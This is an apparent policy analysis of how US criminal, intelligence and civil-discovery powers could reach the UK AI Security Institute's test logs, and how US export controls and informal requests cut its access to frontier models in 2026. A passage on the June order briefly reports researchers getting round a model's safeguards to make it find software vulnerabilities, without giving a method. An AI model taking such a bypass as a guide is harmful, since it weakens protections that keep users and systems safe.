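British cloud companies disliked the guidance. Mark Boost, chief executive of the UK provider Civo, called it "bad for British business", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government under fire over public sector guidance on using overseas clouds*. He argued that data held abroad can fall under foreign law, and that this risk is unacceptable for departments with sensitive health or security information. His point is fair, but Civo sells UK-hosted cloud services and would gain from a rule requiring them.

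Owen Sayers, an IT architect who has worked on national policing systems, disputed the government's claim that the guidance changed nothing. He said the classification policy tightly restricted the use of foreign clouds until June 2023, and departments used them anyway.

The location of data centres seems to have mattered to buyers. In the 57 months before Amazon opened its first UK data centres in December 2016, it sold £2.93 million of services through G-Cloud, the government's main catalogue for cloud services. In the next 57 months it sold £149 million. Government use of cloud was growing anyway, so the new data centres can't explain all of the rise, but British providers lost customers over the same period.

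These figures don't help the British companies, because Amazon and Microsoft can already meet a rule that data must stay in the UK. Companies like Civo need buyers to care who owns the data centre. Ownership affects the reach of US law more than location does, but a preference based on ownership is also harder to defend under the procurement agreement.

### The case for overseas regions

The guidance gives practical reasons for holding data abroad. Foreign cloud regions can be cheaper and may have features that British ones lack. A department that keeps everything in one company's London region could lose all its services in a single failure. Cloud companies also don't install the newest AI chips in all regions at once.

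DSIT has since set out to remove some of these reasons. The *Cloud Challenge Book* asks suppliers to make UK regions match the world's most advanced on price and capability. It also says that customers who want to stay within UK jurisdiction should have at least two fully featured regions to choose from, because one is not enough for resilience.

The cost argument is weak for test logs. At about four characters a token, a conversation of 200,000 tokens takes up 800 kilobytes, and a million of them would fit on a one-terabyte disk, so keeping a second copy elsewhere in Britain would cost very little. AISI can also tolerate a day's outage better than the benefits system. The argument about chips is stronger, because running a large open-weight model takes a lot of modern hardware. AISI might reasonably keep its records in the UK and rent chips abroad for tests whose questions are already public.

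### What the Commons committee recommended

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) describes dependence on overseas technology companies as a weakness that adversaries could exploit. It found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few large suppliers, naming Palantir, Microsoft and AWS. Stan (2026) reported in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies in 2023/24.

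The committee wanted departments to spend a minimum share of their technology budgets with UK-owned startups and smaller companies, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. It also asked the government to define technology sovereignty and explain how it would protect citizens' data if the US used the CLOUD Act. That explanation would be the most useful of these measures for AISI, and probably the cheapest, because it requires legal work rather than new data centres. The committee sells nothing, but some of its evidence came from businesses and trade associations that do.

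Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, doubted that more than a handful of the recommendations would become policy soon. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reported that in October the government agreed to write a strategy for reducing dependence on particular suppliers. The government also admitted that its financial systems could not produce annual figures for digital spending. Published estimates of cloud spending range from about £1 billion to about £10 billion a year, perhaps because they count different things.

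The lower figure comes from *Government launches new cloud buying program* (Woollacott, 2026), which covers a plan announced on 2 December to buy cloud services centrally. The government promises more choice for departments and more opportunities for British companies, and expects the first stage to be in place from late 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced the programme, so AISI, which is now the Cabinet Office's responsibility, may end up choosing from contracts that another department has negotiated.

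The committee's July report, *Science diplomacy*, is more about access to technology than data storage. The government held that Britain could use its alliances and bargaining power to be sovereign without owning every layer of a technology. Lord Vallance, the science minister, had called this approach "pragmatic" in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), citing the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The committee considered the approach inadequate after the US restricted access to Anthropic's latest models, as Computer Weekly described in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

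The committee asked ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability against reliance on trusted partners. According to *Tech sovereignty*, an account of the report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government had refused on national security grounds to list the capabilities it wanted to own. The committee replied that this secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but left British companies "in the dark". The previous government had at least sorted technologies into those to own, develop with partners or obtain from others. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reported the committee's finding that Labour's publications no longer mention this framework. A similar framework would help with test data, because it would require deciding which files justify the expense of British-owned machines.

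### Nationality as a stand-in for trust

techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) argues against judging technology companies by their nationality. techUK is a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as British companies. Its target is a proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, whose highest sovereignty tiers would require suppliers to be under European ownership and control. techUK estimates that excluding the UK would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years. It wants the EU to treat the UK as a trusted partner and to judge suppliers by technical evidence of their security.

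The same argument would count against a British rule that excluded American companies, so it would suit techUK's American members. It is convincing on security, since a supplier's nationality doesn't determine how well it protects its data centres. It is less convincing on legal powers, because nationality helps determine which governments can give a supplier orders, and good security doesn't exempt it from them. Technical evidence answers that concern only if it shows that the supplier can't read the data, for instance because only the customer holds the encryption keys.

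### The £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan

The government has since published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, including £750 million for a national supercomputer and British chip capabilities, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. The people from industry quoted in the article broadly supported the plan, though several have a commercial interest. One runs a data centre company, and another, Alwin Magimay, works for PA Consulting, which advises organisations on technology.

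Magimay nevertheless identified the plan's main limit. A business that hosts its systems in Britain and uses open-weight models still depends on another country if the most capable models belong to companies there. More British computing power could give AISI more capacity to run open-weight models and graders in Britain, but it would not give AISI the weights of a closed American model.

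## How US law can reach test data held in Britain

A US court may order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over a file that the company can retrieve, even if the file is a test log stored in London. Criminal investigators, intelligence agencies and people suing in American courts can all use this power. Cutting off access to a model requires different powers, such as export controls.

### Criminal warrants and the CLOUD Act

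US federal agencies and state and local police can use the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to get customers' data from online companies. The Act covers companies that carry messages and companies that store or process data for the public. These include cloud companies and probably AI developers that sell access through an API.

Investigators normally need a warrant to read prompts, answers or a stored log, and a judge will issue one only if there is probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which usually needs no judge, is enough to get the customer's name, payment details and session times. It would therefore be much easier for an investigator to find out when AISI was testing, and for how long, than what it had asked.

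The 1986 Act didn't mention data abroad, which led to a dispute in 2013 over an email account. Microsoft gave investigators the account records it kept in the US but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress reversed the result in March 2018 with the CLOUD (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) Act. This Act added a section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the US.

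The U.S. Department of Justice says this provision only wrote down what had been the law before 2016. It says the provision gave investigators no new authority to acquire data and didn't change which companies American courts have power over. That is fair, since a prosecutor still needs the same warrant on the same evidence, but a provider can no longer refuse to hand over a file because it is stored in London.

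US law's reach then depends on whether a company has "control" of the data, rather than on where the data is stored (Swire, 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*). The CLOUD Act doesn't define the term. Some American courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could get the data in practice. A cloud company that runs its own London region will usually meet both tests, although it can hand over only encrypted data if AISI holds the only key.

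#### Secrecy and challenges

AISI might never hear about a warrant. Investigators with a warrant don't have to tell the customer, and a judge can forbid the provider from telling them, for example because someone might destroy evidence. In practice, the provider would therefore have to bring any challenge.

The CLOUD Act gives providers one specific ground for challenging a demand, according to Covington's *CLOUD Act Creates New Framework for Cross-Border Data Access* (2018). The customer must not be a US person or live in the US, and disclosure must create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The UK qualifies because it has a data agreement with the US. A court may then cancel or narrow the demand if disclosure would break that law and the interests of justice favour doing so. While the challenge is pending, the provider may tell the foreign government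 about the demand. In Britain it would naturally tell the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit, which handles orders under the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2022). Staff there would then have to recognise the data as AISI's and alert the institute.

It isn't obvious which British law the provider would cite. Data protection law is the usual candidate, but it wouldn't cover a log with no personal data. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors as well as officials, and might cover a log that dealt with defence or security, but it would be hard to apply to a log of a model refusing to help with embezzlement. A confidentiality clause in AISI's contract wouldn't be enough by itself, because the challenge requires a conflict with foreign law.

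Providers can also rely on comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws and interests. Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* reports that the department expects courts to weigh both countries' interests when an order conflicts with foreign law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*, a court has discretion to excuse a company, or reduce its penalty, if foreign law compels it to disobey the order.

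The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give investigators content without an order if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. A developer that saw an unfamiliar account asking how to spread a pathogen might reasonably call the FBI, so AISI has good reason to tell developers which accounts are its own.

### Section 702 and foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of US companies. The UK's protective security agency, NPSA, warns organisations in *Geography and ownership risks for users* (2022) about foreign laws that give governments access to data, but its two examples are Russia and China.

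The agencies don't need a separate court order for each target. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. If the court approves them, the government can issue directives requiring communications and cloud companies to help. The target must be a non-American reasonably believed to be abroad, and the purpose must be foreign intelligence, so the agencies don't have to suspect a crime. According to Michigan Public (2026), they collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year.

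Directives are secret. A company can challenge one before the court, but if the company loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt. The target gets no notice and so has no realistic chance to object.

In April 2024, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which widened the group of companies to include any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already covered, so the change matters most for smaller firms. An American company that only rents out space and power in a data centre could now receive a directive, even if it never handles its customers' files.

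#### The 2026 lapse

The same Act set section 702 to expire in April 2026. After votes on five-year and 18-month renewals failed, Congress extended it to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). A second short extension followed, and section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

Collection under Section 702 continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. The court approved the latest set on 17 March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Precedent is against a company that refuses to comply during the lapse. When Yahoo refused to obey a directive after an earlier surveillance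 law expired in 2008, the court ordered it to comply, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that, as of 18 November, Congress hadn't decided whether to put the renewal in its annual defence bill. The main argument in Washington is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications, a requirement that wouldn't help AISI.

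A permanent lapse of section 702 would help AISI less than it would help most foreigners. Without section 702, the US government would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect an ordinary British academic, but AISI automatically counts as a foreign power because FISA's definition includes any part of a foreign government. These orders mostly concern surveillance carried out inside the US, so they are better suited to collecting prompts that arrive at a developer's American servers than logs stored in London.

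FISA also lets the President authorise some surveillance of foreign powers for up to a year without a court order. The Attorney General must certify, among other things, that there is no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' communications. Surveillance of a test of Claude or GPT through an API would almost certainly fail that condition, because one party to the communications is an American company.

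Politics may protect AISI better than the statute does. A 2010 certification, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the Washington Post in 2014, allowed the National Security Agency to collect information concerning every country except Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners. The current certifications are classified, so outsiders can't check whether Britain is still excluded.

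### Civil lawsuits and the OpenAI logs

People suing in an American federal court can demand documents from their opponent and subpoena outsiders who hold relevant material, without probable cause or any suspicion of crime. Conflict of Laws' *Once More Unto the Breach of Extraterritorial Discovery Under Section 1782* explains that a subpoena covers everything in the recipient's "possession, custody or control", even if the documents are abroad. Someone involved in a case outside the US can sometimes use the same powers, and several federal courts have ordered the production of foreign documents for such cases.

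Civil discovery is more transparent than the government's powers, because the company knows who wants the data and why. The company can argue that the request is irrelevant or too burdensome, and a judge can restrict who sees the material. But AISI might still find out about the request late, since it wouldn't be a party to the case.

Cloud companies can also defend themselves against demands from private litigants, because American courts have generally held that the Stored Communications Act prevents a provider from giving them the contents of a customer's communications. The litigant has to ask the customer instead. This defence is less reliable for an AI developer sued over its own model, because its logs are evidence of what the model does.

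The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that it was deleting conversations that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to users, but in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place.

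The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and to API customers on standard terms, even though these customers had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI told customers that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or API customers with zero data retention. A tester on standard API terms that summer would have expected OpenAI to delete their prompts within 30 days, but OpenAI would have had to keep them indefinitely.

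In October 2025, Wang signed an order ending OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. The publishers kept their access to the logs OpenAI had already saved. In a separate ruling in November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld this in January 2026. Removing those details is a sensible way to protect ordinary users, but it would do little for a tester who needs to keep the questions themselves secret.

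Zero retention protected customers here because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve. Storing the data in the UK would not have given them the same protection, because OpenAI would still have controlled it.

### The UK-US Data Access Agreement

Britain and the US signed an agreement in 2019 that lets each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's online companies. It covers serious crime, defined as offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Its text, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019), appears to give AISI strong protection. American orders under the agreement may not intentionally target a British government body, a company registered in the UK or anyone located there. They also may not target someone else to obtain information about any of these. A provider that thinks an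 order breaks these rules can take its objection to the Home Office, which can stop the US from using the agreement for that order.

However, Article 11 leaves each country's other legal powers intact. A prosecutor who wanted AISI's log could serve an ordinary warrant on Amazon in the US without using the agreement, in which case its protections would not apply.

Requests under the UK-US Data Access Agreement matter more when a British company with no American presence holds the test log, because a US prosecutor would have trouble enforcing a warrant against it. The agreement doesn't compel the company to help. Deedman and Propp (2025) explain in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* that it only removes legal barriers to answering a request, and that some British providers have hesitated for fear of breaking data protection law.

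The US has made little use of its CLOUD Act agreement with the UK. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) reports that in the two years to October 2024, American authorities sent 63 requests to British providers, while British authorities sent 20,142 to American ones. Salgado, formerly Google's director of law enforcement and information security, thinks the low American figure should ease fears about US surveillance. The figure is only partly reassuring, because it excludes warrants served on American companies for data they keep in Britain.

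The agreement came into force in October 2022, and the Justice Department renewed its approval in November 2024. Its five-year term ends in October 2027 unless the two governments extend it, and either can end it with a month's notice. In response to British demands for access to Apple users' encrypted data, Padilla and Lofgren (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, asked the Justice Department whether the UK should still count as a qualifying government. Members of both parties later called for a review or renegotiation of the agreement.

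If the UK lost that status over a dispute about iPhone backups, providers could no longer bring the specific challenge that the CLOUD Act allows and would have to rely on comity alone. US authorities could then find it slightly easier to obtain AISI's test logs.

### Does a foreign government's data get special protection?

The Stored Communications Act contains no exception for foreign governments' files. In 2017, the Justice Department advised prosecutors that they should normally ask an organisation that uses cloud services for its data before going to its provider, unless that would harm the investigation. For AISI, this would probably mean a request from the US government to the UK government. But AISI couldn't enforce this advice in court.

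Sovereign immunity also offers AISI limited protection. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects other countries from most lawsuits in American courts and much of their property from seizure, but it doesn't clearly protect information that a company holds about them. In *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital* (2014), a creditor with unpaid judgments against Argentina had subpoenaed two banks for records of the country's assets around the world. The Supreme Court rejected Argentina's claim of immunity because nothing in the Act provided it. Argentina had already waived its immunity from being sued, so the case differs considerably from a warrant for AISI's logs. Still, AISI would struggle to find a provision that stopped a cloud company from handing over the data.

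The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a diplomatic mission's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are, but a log that AISI creates in London for its own research isn't part of a mission's archives or documents.

### Four places to keep the same log

Even if AISI had decided to keep its log in London, it could still choose among several owners for the machine that holds it. The table shows who might receive an order under US law in each case.

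| Where the log is | Who could receive the order | What the US side would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| London region of a US cloud company | The company | Only what the power itself requires, such as probable cause |
| UK subsidiary of a US company | The parent | That the parent controls the subsidiary's data |
| British company with US business | The company | That a US court has power over it |
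| Data centre that the Crown owns and runs | Perhaps an American contractor | That the contractor controls the data |

US law can most easily reach test data held in an American company's own London region. The company is subject to American courts and can retrieve the data, so storing it in the UK gives the company no defence.

The position of a subsidiary is more arguable, because the British company is a separate legal person and its directors have duties under British law. But the parent can usually replace those directors, and its engineers may already have access to the subsidiary's systems. A court that asked whether the parent had the practical ability to get the data would then probably find that it had control. Separate staff, separate systems and no remote access from the US would strengthen the subsidiary's position, but AISI would still be relying on the parent to risk contempt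 of court for one customer.

An American court must have jurisdiction over the British company before the company's control of the data matters. NYU's *DOJ Releases White Paper Addressing Scope & Implications of CLOUD Act* notes that the CLOUD Act didn't extend American courts' power over foreign providers. Having a few American customers may not be enough to give a court jurisdiction, but a New York office and a large American business might be, at least for matters connected with that business. If a court has jurisdiction, it can reach the company's London data on the same terms as Amazon's. A company with no real connection to the US is much safer, because American investigators would need to use either the Data Access Agreement, which bars them from targeting AISI, or a formal request to the British government, which would then know about the request.

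AISI would also need to check whose machines the British company rents. If its service runs on Amazon's, a US prosecutor can try to get the data from Amazon instead.

If the Crown owns and runs the data centre, there is no cloud company to serve with an order. An American court could try to order the British government to produce its files, but the government could claim sovereign immunity. US law may still reach some of the data through outside suppliers. An American firm that maintains the system remotely may have enough access to count as controlling some of the data, and the software may send diagnostic records back to its maker. US agencies could also try to break into the system, but that would be espionage rather than a use of their legal powers over companies.

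### What the cloud companies admit

Microsoft told a Scottish policing body that it could not guarantee data sovereignty in Microsoft 365, its office software, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT issues guidance to support public sector hosting of cloud workloads*. Sovereignty covers more than protection from American warrants, so the statement doesn't show that anyone in the US had asked for Scottish police data.

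In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

Amazon Web Services also said in 2025 that it had not given the US government any business or government customer's content from outside the US since it began counting such disclosures in 2020. This is good evidence that ordinary criminal warrants seldom lead to such disclosures, but it doesn't cover account records sought by subpoena. US law also makes companies report national security demands in broad bands, such as 0 to 249, so readers can't tell whether a company received none or 200.

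The companies' statements are compatible with their critics' main point, because a provider that has never disclosed such data may still be unable to promise that it never will.

### Has it happened to test data?

No public case shows an American authority or litigant using these powers to obtain AISI's test data. This is some evidence that civil litigants have not done so, because civil disputes usually appear in court records. It is weaker evidence about criminal warrants, which can stay sealed for years, and almost no evidence about section 702 directives, which are secret.

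The most likely route is probably a lawsuit against a developer. If someone claimed that a model had helped with an attack, their lawyers would want to know what the company had learned from safety tests beforehand. They could ask the developer for AISI's findings and any test prompts and answers it had kept. A criminal case could lead to similar requests if thieves had used a tester's account.

American officials would have less reason to seek a warrant for the London log, because the developer already has the prompts and answers and may have told the government what AISI found. They would gain more from the parts of the log that the developer never received, such as AISI's scores and marking scheme.

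## How the US government can block UK access to a model

Keeping the London log away from American courts and agencies would not give AISI access to the next model. In June 2026 the US government used a legal order to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. In September, according to officials on both sides, it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. Neither measure concerned the data AISI already had.

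### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

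This much is well established, because Anthropic published its account the same day, a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg later published the letter.

The reasons for the order are less clear, because Lutnick gave none. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the bypass as far more serious than Anthropic did and said the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official gave the further reason that the models had to stay locked until the US had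 strengthened its own national security systems. That reason matters most for AISI, because it could apply to any model that is good enough at hacking, however strong its safeguards.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was at first restored only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over its foreign partners. So the government kept some influence over who got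 Mythos after the legal restriction ended.

#### Did AISI lose access in June?

The order very probably cut off AISI's access. It covered foreign persons wherever they were, and the published wording contains no exception for allied governments. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before release and that they were now unavailable worldwide, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She didn't say whether AISI had kept some special access. If AISI did lose Mythos 5, it may not have got it back until after 1 July, since the first organisations to regain it were American.

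### The delay to GPT-5.6

In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request from an unnamed source, and OpenAI then confirmed the arrangement in a blog post. The company called the limit a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

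This request showed that the government could delay a model without a licence requirement. It delayed access for American customers as well as foreign ones, and it concerned the model's release, so it doesn't show that AISI went without GPT-5.6 for testing. CNBC then reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for both companies' restricted models. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

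### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations had the model and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. It did not say whether the government had asked the company to exclude AISI or the company had decided to do so itself. OpenAI was still cooperating at that point. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

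On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not answer either news organisation. The evidence for the request comes from anonymous officials, but they work for two governments with different interests and their accounts agree.

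#### Security or protectionism?

The American official who spoke to Politico said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The security argument is serious. HSF Kramer cites news reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, and a few weeks' head start would give American staff time to repair them. AISI is a friendly tester, but it is part of a foreign government with its own intelligence services.

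British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the Financial Times report that ITPro describes. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a related fear that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models.

The June order is poor evidence of protectionism because it also cut off American customers' access. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. What happened in September looks more like protectionism, since American organisations had Mythos 5.1 while AISI did not, but a US-first security review would produce the same pattern, at least for a while. A better test is how long AISI has to wait after the American review ends.

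### The October reversal and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and would again let American developers give AISI early access. Reuters could not immediately get comment from Donald Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) notes that the Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

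Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had launched that model 40 days before the reported reversal.

Butcher's summary also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models AISI could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Telegraph was right about this, AISI had lost access to DeepMind's models even though the company has its headquarters in London.

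Anthropic has since loosened its terms. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organisations, without limiting access to American ones. This is consistent with the reported reversal, but it doesn't show that AISI tested the model before release.

### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and software as well as physical goods. It usually publishes a rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June order was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

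According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One covers military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it does not obviously justify refusing a British civil servant access to a model. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if the law lets the government control a model, the government must still show that using the model is an export. Suppose an AISI researcher in London sends Fable 5 a question through the API. The weights stay on a server in the US, and only the answer reaches the UK. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

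If the same researcher asks the question while visiting San Francisco, nothing leaves the country, but the regulations' "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's home country. This allows an order to depend on the user's nationality as well as their location. However, the rule applies only to a release, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not one. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model.

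The government's best reply is probably that enough access can give away part of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

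Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's position more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber-weapon might qualify. But this argument supports blocking dangerous answers more clearly than blocking every foreign user. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law covered it.

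Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts didn't help anyone in the meantime, because a company with 90 minutes to comply, and penalties if it doesn't, will usually switch the model off before disputing the order.

A second order could more easily target foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June episode to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users this way next time, it could cut off AISI while leaving American customers connected, and the US government would face fewer complaints at home.

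### How a request works without an order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days to review certain models before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the scheme is, because a developer that refuses to cooperate may face last-minute export controls.

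According to the official quoted by Axios, the administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause its June release, and sent the export control letter when that failed. Anthropic therefore had good reason to take a request seriously in September. It had also promised in June to give US agencies expanded early access to models that matter for national security. Officials may not have needed to threaten a second order, and no public evidence shows that they did.

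A US government request to a developer is harder for AISI to contest than an order. There is no licence to apply for and no formal decision to challenge in court, and the developer can present the outcome as its own choice. AISI can complain to the developer, which may privately agree with it, or ask ministers to raise the matter with the US government.

AISI also has no publicly known contractual right to access models. The published memoranda aren't binding, so a company can withhold a model without breaching them. A binding contract would help somewhat if the White House only asked a developer to withhold a model, because the developer would have to weigh displeasing the White House against breaching the contract. It would help much less against an export control order, because a British contract can't authorise an American company to break American law.

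A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This makes sense because it was the US government that stopped access. However, it would probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in both June and September. It might more readily agree to a time limit on its own reviews, after which AISI could start its review.

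### The email account at the International Criminal Court

An earlier case shows how a government can make a company withdraw a service that someone is already using. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The sanctions barred Americans and American companies from providing him services. That May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

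Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has denied that the company ever stopped or suspended services to the court as an institution. Microsoft also said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The company confirmed that Khan lost the service, but did not make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

Encrypting Khan's emails would not have saved his account, because nobody had to read them to cut it off. Storing them in the Netherlands would not have saved it either, as long as an American company ran the service. Khan could replace his email provider within days, but AISI can't get Mythos from another supplier.

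### Which hosting choices would have helped?

| Episode | Keeping the records on British-run machines | Using the service through an American company's UK data centre | Running a substitute on British-run machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Earlier test logs stay available | No help | AISI can test an open-weight model, but not Fable or Mythos |
| Limit on GPT-5.6 | Earlier test logs stay available | No help | Same problem |
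| Mythos 5.1 and the September request | No logs exist for a model AISI never received | No help | Same problem |
| Khan's email | Old messages stay available | No help | Email continues |

The third column matters because using a UK cloud region does not guarantee access to a model. When the June controls ended, Anthropic still had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a tester who had used the model through one of them would have lost access too. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the restriction could also cover internal tools and automated agents that called the models through an API. That could include AISI's Inspect, whichever country it ran in.

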